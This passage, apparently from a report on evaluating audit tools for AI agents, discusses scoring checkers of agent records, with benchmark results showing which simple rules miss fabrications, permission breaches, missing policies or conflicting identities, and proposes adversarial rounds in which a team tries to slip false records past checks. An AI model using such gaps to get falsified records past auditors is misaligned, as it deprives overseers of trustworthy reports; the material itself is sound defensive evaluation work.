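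Separate scores for each type of fault matter because a combined score depends on how common each type is in the test. Suppose a checker finds 95% of omissions, 90% of fabrications and 10% of permission breaches. On a test with 800 omissions, 100 fabrications and 100 permission breaches, it finds 86% of all faults. On a test with equal numbers of each, it finds 65%. A reader given only these combined scores could not tell that the checker misses 90% of permission breaches.

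The choice of harmless records matters as much. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests an auditing program on ten attacks and ten harmless runs in each of two simulated systems. The program's first stage flagged one of the 20 harmless runs. The paper says future tests should include harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations. If the harmless runs contain no such operations, a program could get a low false alarm rate just by flagging every sensitive action.

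CatchBench, a test by members of Zhao's group, shows why trivial rules are useful as baselines. It measures how well a method can spot agents whose settings give them more privileges than they need, using 1,187 configurations from six sources. Methods are scored by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both misses and false alarms. A set of five rules based on security guidance scored 0.654, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. On two of the six sources, flagging everything did slightly better than the rules. On another, a rule that looked only at the order of the declarations got a perfect score, so a high score on that source is little evidence that a method detects excessive privileges.

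*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether a checker can tell when records are too incomplete or contradictory to answer questions about an agent's decision, such as who authorized it. Its 64 artificial cases cover eight kinds of record in eight conditions. The records are complete in one condition and have faults in the others, such as a missing policy, missing approvals or conflicting identities.

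| Checking rule | Inadequate records accepted, as a share of all 64 cases | Complete records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 87.5% | 0 of 8 |
| Accept if there is a trace of the decision | 75% | 0 of 8 |
| Accept if there is a record in a valid format | 75% | 0 of 8 |
| Accept if there is a ledger entry, such as a signed or hash-chained record | 50% | 0 of 8 |
| Apply a strict validator for each kind of record | 0% | 0 of 8 |
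| Solozobov's scorer, which checks each property | 0% | 0 of 8 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 8 of 8 |

The rule that trusted signed or hash-chained records accepted every case with a missing policy. All three rules that checked only whether a record was present also accepted every case with conflicting identities, in which entries disagree about who acted or who approved. These rules don't compare entries, so they can't detect the contradiction.

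Solozobov's own scorer rejected all the inadequate records, but its judgments of whether the evidence was sufficient for individual properties were correct only 56% of the time, and only 25% of the time in cases with conflicting identities. It could therefore flag an inadequate record but often misjudged which parts were reliable, which an investigator would need to know to decide what to look at next. Solozobov reports no trivial baseline for these property scores, so it is hard to tell how much better than guessing they are.

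The same author built the benchmark and the scorer, and the labels come from the rules that created the damage. The benchmark has only eight complete cases. Even if these were a random sample of real records, a scorer that rejected none of them could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 31%, at 95% confidence.

Planted faults also don't adapt to the checker, unlike the agents in Gans and Holden's model. A company can add a round in which one team knows the rules and tries to get false records past them, while another team investigates. Recording each team's hours, as Freiling and Hösch did, would show whether hiding a fault takes more work than finding it.
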